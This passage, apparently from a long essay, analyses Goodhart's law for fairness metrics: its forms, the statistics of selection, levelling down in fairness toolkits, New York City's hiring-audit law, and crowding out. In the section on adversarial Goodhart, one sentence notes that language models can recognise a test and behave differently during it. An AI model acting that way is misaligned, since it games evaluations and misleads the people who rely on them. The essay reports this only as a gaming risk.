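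*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the value. Often the metric was a symptom of the value, and the regulator changes only the symptom. Weerts and colleagues describe a deadly disease that is more common in one group because its members lack access to good food. In a fairer world, both groups would eat equally well and fall ill equally often, and a screening tool would pick equal shares of each for preventive treatment. But forcing the tool to pick equal shares now doesn't improve anyone's access to food. Suppose 20 of 100 people in the poorer group and 10 of 100 in the richer group will fall ill. If the tool has to pick 15 from each, at least five people in the poorer group will miss treatment they need, and at least five healthy people in the richer group will suffer severe side effects from treatment they don't need.

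Here the metric changes after the intervention, but the other things that should change with the value, such as diet and rates of illness, do not. This can happen even if the regulator's understanding was correct beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a correct model of wind speeds that becomes wrong once somebody has used it to build many windmills, because the windmills slow the wind.

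*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party whose goals differ from the regulator's. Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.7. Before the next round, it discourages 20 women with weak applications from applying. It now interviews 35 of 80 women, or 43.75%, and the ratio rises to 0.875. The employer passes the four-fifths rule without interviewing any more women. This is *gaming*, raising a metric in ways that do not serve the value behind it. The US guidelines make an exception for discouraged applicants, but an auditor who sees only the selection rates cannot tell that the exception applies.

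A company can also game a metric by publishing only its favorable audits. Language models can themselves distort results, because they can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it. Typical signs of gaming are scores that bunch just above the threshold and improvements that begin when a penalty is introduced, without a matching change in measures that carry no penalty.

Manheim and Garrabrant call many of these cases "cobra effects", after a story that colonial authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Agents can also "stumble into" such failures without bad intent, according to *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Goodhart observes in *Goodhart’s law* that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, and may tolerate manipulation by those they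 regulate.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The adversary does work through the other three mechanisms, as when the employer intervened in its own pool of applicants. But the category is useful in practice because a regulator can correct for random error with better statistics, while an employer that has gamed one metric can study and game its replacement.

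### How much of a high score is real

A short equation shows how large the regressional effect is. Let M be the metric, G the value and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them:

M = G + ξ

We measure M, G and ξ from their own averages, so all three have a mean of zero. We also assume that G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance. If a tool scores M = 10, those ten points are the sum of G and ξ. Because the two have identical distributions, the expected value of each is 5, so on average only half of a high score comes from G.

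If the variances differ, the expected value is

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

When the variance of the discrepancy is a quarter of the variance of the value, for example, 80% of a high score is real.

Strict selection also weakens the correlation between M and G. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all tools but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers. Those tools have similar values of M, so M is a poor guide to which of them is best. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly. Meanwhile, the average G of the selected tools keeps rising. A regulator in this situation would be wrong to trust the exact scores or ranking, but could still get fairer tools by raising the threshold.

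### When the highest scores go with worse outcomes

The result changes if the discrepancy has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a value G spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a discrepancy that follows a power law, with a probability density proportional to 1/x^β. Discrepancies above a high enough threshold exceed it by an average of the threshold divided by β − 2, so the average excess grows with the threshold.

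Suppose β is 3.5 and we consider only candidates who score above 2. A candidate with the best possible value, G = 1, needs a discrepancy of at least 1 to pass this threshold. The discrepancy exceeds that minimum by 1/1.5 = 0.67 on average, so these candidates score 2.67 on average. A candidate with the worst value, G = 0, needs a discrepancy of at least 2, and the average excess is 2/1.5 = 1.33. These candidates score 3.33 on average, so above the threshold a higher score goes with a worse outcome.

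As the threshold rises, the average G of those who pass goes up at first and then falls back to 0.5, the average with no selection. It cannot fall below 0.5 while G and ξ are independent, because a candidate with a higher G always has at least as good a chance of passing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for cases where the discrepancy has a heavy tail: selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, even when the correlation between metric and value is 0.99.

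Without independence, G has no such floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which G falls without limit as the threshold rises, even though the discrepancy averages zero at every level of G. They also simulated an algorithm whose recommendations change the user's tastes. The metric underestimated this effect, but its correlation with the true goal, user satisfaction, was still 0.8 across versions of the algorithm. Of 100,000 versions, the one that did best on the metric scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the one that did best on the goal. The simulation is very simplified, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard it as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a strong correlation is not enough to make a metric safe to maximize.

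Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when the value and the discrepancy are related. They distinguish four outcomes by what happens among those who pass as the threshold keeps rising:

| Form | Correlation between metric and value | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
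| Weak | Not specified | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

(The terms have shifted slightly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law example "strong" because the correlation turns negative, but it counts as weak in the table.)

In the benign form, the law does no harm to the value. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the outcome for normal distributions even if G and ξ are correlated, provided that G varies more than ξ. The proviso is important for regulation. When the two are correlated, the real share of a high score is

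(Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 × Cov)

where Cov is the covariance of G and ξ. Suppose that the companies with the least fair tools do the most gaming, so that Cov is −2, while Var(G) is 1 and Var(ξ) is 9. The share is then −1/6. A tool that scores six points above average will, on average, be one point *less* fair than the average tool. Gaming by the worst companies can thus reverse the meaning of a score without any heavy tail.

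Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form has a heavy tail, and its large discrepancies occur mostly where G is small. As the threshold rises, G falls toward zero, and surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. So an auditor cannot judge the danger from the size of the errors alone, and also has to ask who is making them.

The theorems describe thresholds that rise without limit, whereas an impact ratio cannot exceed 1 and so cannot have a power-law tail. A similar effect can still occur near the maximum. Suppose 30 of 1,000 employers have a ratio above 0.98, ten through fair hiring and 20 through gaming. If a regulator gives awards to those 30, two-thirds will go to employers who gamed the ratio. If it sets a pass mark that 600 employers clear, the same 20 will make up about 3% of those who pass. The ratio is therefore safer for setting a moderate pass mark than for identifying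 the best employers.

### Fairness as a constraint in training

Developers who write a fairness metric into an algorithm usually train a model to predict as accurately as possible subject to a constraint, such as equal error rates for men and women. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness metrics are particularly sensitive to Goodhart's law when developers use them this way, because the constraint includes the metric but not the assumptions that justify it. Training therefore favors whichever way of meeting the constraint reduces accuracy the least, even if it defeats the constraint's purpose.

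One of their cases is a disease that is equally common in two groups but more often symptomless in one, so a tool finds fewer cases there. Equal treatment rates seem fair because equal shares of both groups need treatment. But to equalize the rates, the tool has to pick more people without symptoms from the group where it finds fewer cases, and it has no evidence about which of them are ill. Many may suffer side effects from treatment they do not need, while others who are ill still go untreated.

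In other circumstances the constraint works as intended. If biased managers have lowered all the women's appraisal scores by roughly the same amount, a hiring tool can lower the pass mark for women by that amount and largely undo the bias. An algorithm that uses only the gap in selection rates will treat the two cases alike.

Weerts and colleagues explain well how a constraint can fail, but they do not show that fairness metrics are more sensitive than others. They reason from stylized examples, mostly about one algorithm, and do not compare fairness metrics with, say, metrics for hospital waiting times. A simpler reason to worry more about training than about an ordinary office target is that training can search a vast number of possible models for the one that meets the target with the least sacrifice elsewhere, whereas a personnel manager might think of only a handful of ways to improve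 a ratio.

### Levelling down

The easiest way to close a gap between two groups often involves making things worse for the group that was doing better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this *levelling down* and objects to it where one group's loss brings no gain to the other. Its example is a tool that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients.

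Suppose that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and that the tool flags 90 of the White patients and 70 of the Black patients. The developers lower the risk score at which the tool flags a Black patient, and it now finds 80. Going further would produce more false alarms than the hospital can accept. There is still a gap of ten, which the developers can close by raising the cut-off for White patients:

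| | White patients found | Black patients found | Gap | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 90 | 70 | 20 | 160 |
| Lower cut-off for Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 | 170 |
| Higher cut-off for White patients | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |

The final step equalizes the false negative rates at 20% by missing ten more cancers among White patients, without finding any more among Black patients. The tool in the last row detects no more cancers overall than the original, yet anyone who judges the three versions by the gap alone will choose it.

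Levelling down happens because parity does not specify a level, not because particular software has a bug. A tool can equalise selection rates, for example, by selecting everybody, nobody or the same share of each group. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint, and accuracy suffers least when the tool changes its decisions about borderline cases. Both groups have borderline cases, so the most accurate solution is to move some people up in one group and some down in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and others that this is optimal if the scores are calibrated.

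If a tool is less accurate for one group at every possible cut-off, no choice of cut-offs will equalize the error rates. One well-known algorithm then makes some decisions about the better-served group at random until its error rates are as high as the other group's. Weerts and colleagues point out that two identical patients may then receive different answers, and that the randomness does not improve predictions for the less well-served group.

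Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for levelling down in two popular fairness toolkits. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on a standard dataset about adults' incomes, after making the model flexible enough to treat men and women differently. They enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Under each metric, the gap narrowed because the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. IBM's AI Fairness 360 produced the same pattern on German credit data.

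The worse-off group gained in all of these runs, so the runs do not show that the other group's losses were pointless. Whether such losses are pointless depends on the setting. An employer with 90 interview slots can give one to a woman only by taking it from someone else, and Weerts and colleagues accept that a man's rejection can then create an opportunity for a woman. In medical diagnosis, a missed cancer creates no such opportunity for anyone. Earlier tests of image-recognition models by Zietlow and others are more troubling. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most of the fairness methods in those tests narrowed the gap between groups but, on average, found a smaller share of the true cases in *every* group.

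A developer who uses standard reports may not notice any of this, because such reports tend to give only the difference between groups. That difference is zero whether the tool finds 90 cancers in each group or 10. Reporting each group's rate would reveal the problem and take almost no extra work.

Levelling down is mainly a case of causal Goodhart. The gap was a symptom of worse care for Black patients, and the last adjustment closed it without improving their care, which can happen without anyone intending it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gaps as a warning sign and object only to using them to decide which model to deploy.

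### Why "ceases to be a good measure" is too strong

The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Strathern's wording cannot be right. Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have thought that every target destroys its measure. If a vaccination program aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases is still a good measure of how much smallpox there is. The essay concludes that Goodhart's law applies to indirect measures, which rely on a statistical relationship with something else, not to direct counts of the thing one cares about.

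A reader replied that nobody can count smallpox cases directly, only the cases that somebody detects and reports. Officials could lower the number detected by testing less, and the number reported by punishing those who report. This weakens the essay's distinction but does not eliminate it. Honest record-keeping can mostly overcome the practical difficulties of counting smallpox cases, but even a perfectly accurate count of job interviews would not measure fairness.

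For ethical values, then, the objection means that Goodhart's law applies to the inference drawn from a metric rather than to the metric's accuracy. Even when a penalty depends on an employer's selection rates, they still accurately describe whom it selected, as long as the records are honest. But the penalty makes the rates weaker evidence of whether it selected fairly. Most metrics for ethical values depend on such an inference, so the law covers nearly all of them.

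The benign cases also show that the inference does not always fail, so Goodhart's "tend to" is more accurate than Strathern's "ceases". The tendency's strength will vary between rules, and it should be strongest where a good score is valuable and easier to fake than to earn.

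## What New York City's hiring audits show about compliance with a number

New York City has produced the fullest public record of what happens when a fairness metric becomes law. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish impact ratios for some of the software they use to decide whom to hire or promote. Two teams of researchers and the state's auditors have since examined the results.

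### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores résumés. An employer may use one to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

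The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For tools that give scores, the ratios use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

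Local Law 144 sets no passing score. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking it. The employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination, but the department does not enforce those and refers such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

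Permission to use a tool depends on whether an audit exists, not on what the auditor found, so the impact ratio is not strictly the target. It still matters indirectly, because a published figure below 0.8 might attract a lawsuit or put off applicants.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

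Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. One bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on a résumé review and an interview, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it does not need one. Applicants cannot see these weights, and many employers have probably never written them down.

The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. The department's answers exclude software that searches a bank of résumés, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. A system that decides who hears about a job, as Facebook's ad delivery does, therefore needs no audit. Employers are responsible for getting the audit, although most lease their tools from vendors, who know far more about how the tools work.

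### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers about five months after enforcement began and recorded what they could find from 391 employers. Only 18 (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

Investigators found no audit for some 95% of these employers, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of them were breaking the law. An employer whose audit is missing may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have emailed its notices to candidates, or posted its audit on a page that is hard to find. Or it may have seen the results and decided that publishing them was too risky. Some of this conduct is lawful and some is not, but an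 outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Investigators can count the employers that comply, but they cannot treat a missing audit as a violation because they do not know whether the law required one.

An employer in doubt has little financial reason to publish. At $1,500 a day, a full year of violations would cost at most $547,500, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing an audit can also give the company's opponents evidence, because it discloses selection rates that the EEOC would usually have to pursue a complaint to learn. A nervous employer may therefore be safest if it never tests its tool.

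Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits in a longer search for *Auditing the Audits*, which took hundreds of hours between July 2023 and late 2024. Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring software. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of job. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though much of it may not meet the law's definition.

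The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. One report vanished before the researchers had saved a proper copy. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. For the other 12, the employer or vendor may have stopped, been late, or put the new report somewhere else.

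### How 53% and 96% can both be right

The two studies' results seem to disagree, mostly because the studies counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual impact ratios. They collected 13 distinct reports with 386 ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8.

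| What the researchers counted | Share with a low ratio |
|---|---|
| Single impact ratios (Wright and colleagues) | 4% |
| Sets of ratios for one tool, such as all those by race (Gerchick and colleagues) | 23% |
| Whole audits (Gerchick and colleagues) | 53% |

The city's rules include a hypothetical audit with 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them. Twenty-two of the ratios (96%) are above 0.8. The other, for Native American and Alaska Native women, is 0.789, so an audit can have nearly all its ratios above 0.8 and still count among those with at least one below.

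That group has 17 applicants, and the tool selected seven of them. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because the group makes up less than 2% of the applicants in the example, the auditor could also have left it out, and the audit would then have had no low ratio.

The 53% figure therefore does not mean that half the tools discriminate. The reports Wright and colleagues collected had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, since those in a set share a denominator. The samples also differ, because Gerchick and colleagues covered a longer period and more employers.

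All of the low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex, and none came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The other 59% had no clear pattern, which is roughly what small samples would produce by chance. Some of the low ratios may still reflect real barriers, but a reader would need group sizes and a significance test to tell which. The 2% exclusion reduces some of this noise, but it often removes Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants from the audit.

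### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many people do not state their race or sex when they apply for a job. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had given it. The city does not let auditors infer it, whether with software or by other means. Auditors must report how many applicants are missing this information and calculate the ratios from the rest.

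Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the unknown applicants could make. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. In the extreme case, all the unknown applicants belong to this group. If the tool rejected every one of them, the group's selection rate is s/(a + x). If it selected every one, the rate is (s + x)/(a + x). The true rate therefore lies between these bounds:

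s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

If a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50% of men, the audit would report a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. But the tool might also have screened 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. At worst, all 50 were women and none was selected, so the women's rate was 40/150 = 26.7%, for a ratio of 0.53. At best, all 50 were women and all were selected, so the rate was 90/150 = 60%, for a ratio of 1.2. (Women would then be the most selected group, and the city's formula would give them a ratio of 1 and men 0.83.) So the published figure of 0.8 is compatible with a large disadvantage for women or a moderate advantage.

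On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried assuming that these applicants are divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, and the figure fell to 28%. In the example, if the tool also judged 100 known men, this assumption makes 25 of the 50 unknown applicants women, and the ratio is between 0.64 and 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect such data, and they doubt that this assumption holds either.

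Both percentages count a ratio as potentially low if it would be low in the worst case, where every unknown applicant belonged to the group and was rejected. Neither therefore estimates how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. The employer usually knows how many unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 in the example, then at worst the 30 it rejected were all women and the 20 it selected were all men. If the men's rate stays at 50% for simplicity, the range for the women's ratio narrows from 0.53–1.2 to 0.62–1.0. The city's rules do not require auditors to publish how many unknown applicants the tool selected, so a reader usually cannot do this calculation.

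### Invented data, copies and mistakes

Auditors normally have to use "historical data", meaning records of how the tool judged real candidates. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, they may use "test data" instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no requirements for test data beyond an explanation of where it came from, "to allow for flexibility" in a new field.

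About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In one, the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. About half of every group will then score above the median, so in a large sample all the impact ratios will be close to 1, however the real tool behaves. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Such audits fulfil a legal requirement, but applicants cannot learn anything about the tool from them.

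Audits that used historical data also often left readers unable to tell how much of it came from the company that posted the audit. An auditor may pool records from several employers, and an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results that appeared more than once without explanation, sometimes in different companies' reports. They call these *silent duplicates*, and all of them came from audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling could explain the duplicates innocently, but a job seeker comparing two companies might have seen the same results for both without knowing it.

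Many audits departed from the city's formula, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The result can never be more than 1, but 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1. DCI also conducted most of these audits, and the method it described for combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. In some audits, a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. The law requires the date when the employer began using the tool, but 86% of audits omitted it.

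Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most of the applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

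### How the city enforced the law

The department responsible for Local Law 144 mainly protects consumers and workers. In June 2025 its then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had not received many complaints, and it preferred to educate employers first.

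Few complaints may not mean few violations, because applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it, and those who called the city may not have got through. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

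The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement system ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems, which Timko and Schmidt say concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

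Some of these potential violations may turn out not to be violations. But the ACLU or Cornell University had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits, so these companies were probably among the more compliant employers, and the review could not catch a company that had published nothing.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to investigate all the potential violations or to study why complaints were so rare, saying there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Null compliance makes that reply hard to refute, since nobody can tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted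 it.

The department has since become more aggressive overall. In May 2026, Levine reported that the department could employ up to 561 people, more than ever before (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). The testimony lists actions against delivery apps, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144, though the list may not be complete. By November, WilmerHale was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

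The Justice Department has issued an opinion against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines, and the EEOC plans to withdraw them, so a low published ratio is now less likely to lead to a federal case. That might make employers less afraid to publish, but it also gives them less reason to fix a tool with a low ratio. Local Law 144 has its own definition of the impact ratio, so the metric would remain after the guidelines were withdrawn. But the law takes its list of racial groups from the EEO-1 report, which the EEOC has voted to scrap, so the city may have to write its own.

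Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut modelled part of a new law on New York City's, but from October 2027 it will require notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. Courts there may still consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias.

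### Gaming, selective disclosure, error and avoidance

Honest error is the easiest explanation to support from the published audits. A missing start date, or a selection rate that contradicts the figures beside it, gives an employer no obvious advantage. Some auditors who departed from the formula also openly described the method they used instead.

*Lawful avoidance* means arranging or describing one's practices so that a rule does not apply. The definition in the city's rules allows this, because an employer can avoid the law by giving a score slightly less weight. Wright and colleagues expect many employers and their lawyers to be confused about the law's scope or to look for lawful ways out of it. The published audits come from companies that did not avoid the law, so they do not show how many others did.

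*Selective disclosure* means publishing good results and withholding bad ones. Suppose 100 employers test their tools and half get a low ratio. If all 50 with good results publish but only ten of the others do, 83% of the published audits will look good. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. That is plausible, but most of the tools may really have selected each group at similar rates, or their developers may have aimed for 0.8 in advance. Employers do not hide every low ratio, since 53% of audits include one. Selective disclosure can also be legal, because an employer that stops using a tool after a bad result has no duty to publish it.

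The evidence for gaming is weakest. The closest example is the use of random test scores, which produce good ratios whether or not the tool is fair. But the rules permitted test data, and without the tool's real scores nobody can tell whether the random ones improved its ratios. Gerchick and colleagues did not examine whether ratios cluster just above 0.8, as they probably would if employers were adjusting their tools to pass, but they have published their data, so others could check.

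Researchers warn about *discrimination-hacking*, in which an auditor chooses data or models because they give favorable fairness results, then presents those results as representative. The name comes from "p-hacking", where a scientist tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Proving that an auditor did this would require the results they left out, which the city does not ask for.

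*Symbolic compliance* is a broader term for adopting the visible forms a rule calls for, such as an audit or a notice, without changing the practice the rule was meant to change. Under Local Law 144, an employer can do this without any dishonesty by commissioning a competent audit, publishing a ratio of 0.6, sending every notice on time and hiring exactly as before. The law's designers hoped publicity would make hiring fairer, because job seekers could avoid unfair employers and vendors would compete to offer fairer tools. But few audits are online, and most of those are hard to find or read, so job seekers have had little chance to use them to avoid unfair employers.

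Nobody can tell from this record whether discrimination in hiring fell after July 2023. Employers did not publish comparable audits before the law, and those that published afterwards chose to do so. Comparing 2023 with 2024 also reveals little, because some auditors reused old data and few reports identify the version of the tool. A change in the ratio could therefore come from the software, the applicants or the choice of data. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

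The law created a public record where almost none had existed, and researchers found the faults in the audits by reading them. A separate law, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. Its title does not mention job applicants, although all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found concerned hiring.

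## The argument that metrics crowd out what they leave out

Even an accurate metric can do harm if companies neglect other values to score well on it. New York City's audits of hiring tools, for example, measure only differences between sexes and races, not any other effects the tools might have on applicants.

### What counts as crowding out

*Crowding out* happens when rewarding a measured value causes people to put less effort into an unmeasured one. In the 2000s, England's health service set hospitals a target for emergency department waiting times. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that some hospitals responded by canceling scheduled operations and moving staff to the emergency department.

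Neglect differs from crowding out because the unmeasured value received little effort even before the metric was rewarded. In the 1990s, the United States began to require a side-impact crash test for cars, using a single dummy modeled on an average man of the 1960s. Jane Wu's *Measurement for Dummies* examines how people of other sizes fared. Carmakers with little commitment to safety and little testing expertise cut deaths among occupants of the dummy's size by about 63%, but achieved no significant improvement for anyone else, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*. These carmakers neglected smaller and larger people, but nothing suggests that they had been protecting them and stopped.

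People can also keep working toward a value that is hard to measure. Parents work hard at raising kind children, though nobody scores kindness. A company that publishes ethical principles purely for publicity has crowded something out only if the publicity replaced real work.

To show crowding out, one has to estimate how much effort people would have made without the reward. A systematic review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, does this for a British scheme that pays family doctors for meeting quality indicators, by comparing care under the scheme with earlier trends. After one year, there was no strong evidence of any effect on unrewarded care. After three years, there was some evidence of small declines.

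### The argument and a worked example

The argument that ethical metrics crowd out other values has four premises:

1. Effort and attention are limited, and work on different values draws on the same supply.
2. Effort goes where the rewards are, and rewards follow metrics.
3. Some values are much harder to measure than others.
4. Nothing else protects the values that are hard to measure.

The conclusion is that rewarding a metric lowers the values it leaves out.

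Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between fairness (f) and human agency (a), and the total value of its work is

√f + √a

Because of the square roots, each unit of work on a value adds less than the one before. An even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47, the highest possible total. If a law rewards only fairness and the company puts all ten units into it, the total is √10 = 3.16, which is 29% lower. Fairness rises from 2.24 to 3.16, but agency falls from 2.24 to zero.

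The size of the loss depends on the assumptions. If later units of work achieved as much as the first ones, the total would be the same however the company divided its effort. The loss is small if the company needs only seven units to pass a bias test and still spends three on agency. The total is √7 + √3 ≈ 4.38, which is 2% below the best. A pass mark can therefore do less damage than a reward that keeps growing with the score, as long as the company does some work that nobody rewards.

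Fairness work may also help agency. If engineers let applicants see and contest a decision to catch biased results, applicants gain some control over what happens to them. Suppose each unit of fairness work does as much for agency as k units of work on agency itself. The total is then √f + √(a + kf).

| Overlap (k) | Best possible total | Total if all effort goes to fairness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
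| 0 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 4.59 | 4.16 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 4.83 | 4.74 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 5.16 | 5.16 | None |

An overlap of just 0.1 removes about two-thirds of the loss. With an overlap of 0.4, the company does best by working only on fairness. Agency still does worse than under an even split, because it gets the equivalent of four units of work instead of seven, but the gain in fairness is larger.

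### An employee with two tasks

Economists have a more general model of the problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and argued that a fixed salary would be better than a bonus based only on what tests can measure.

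Holmström and Milgrom prove that rewarding a metric can crowd out what it leaves out, using the example of a contractor who renovates a home. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor will work 40 hours for a fixed fee and does not mind how the hours are divided. The homeowner can then ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. But if the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the contractor spends all 40 on speed. A renovation done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, so the best bonus is zero.

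This result holds only if time spent on one task makes time on the other equally more burdensome to the contractor, the unmeasured task is essential, and the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. The bonus cannot crowd out care that the contractor would never have taken. Likewise, a fairness metric cannot reduce a company's work on human agency if the company was not doing any.

Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best bonus when the tasks compete less directly. If the employer can measure one task without error and the employee does some of both, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

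bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of one more unit of the measured and the unmeasured task, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose both benefits are $10. If the tasks do not affect each other, d is 0 and the best bonus is $10. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus is $5, and if it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is zero. But if practicing basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative. If d is −0.5, the best bonus is $15, more than the measured work is worth by itself.

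The model therefore supports both sides of the debate about metrics. To decide how strongly to reward fairness, a regulator has to know whether fairness work displaces work on other values or makes it easier.

### An objective that leaves something out

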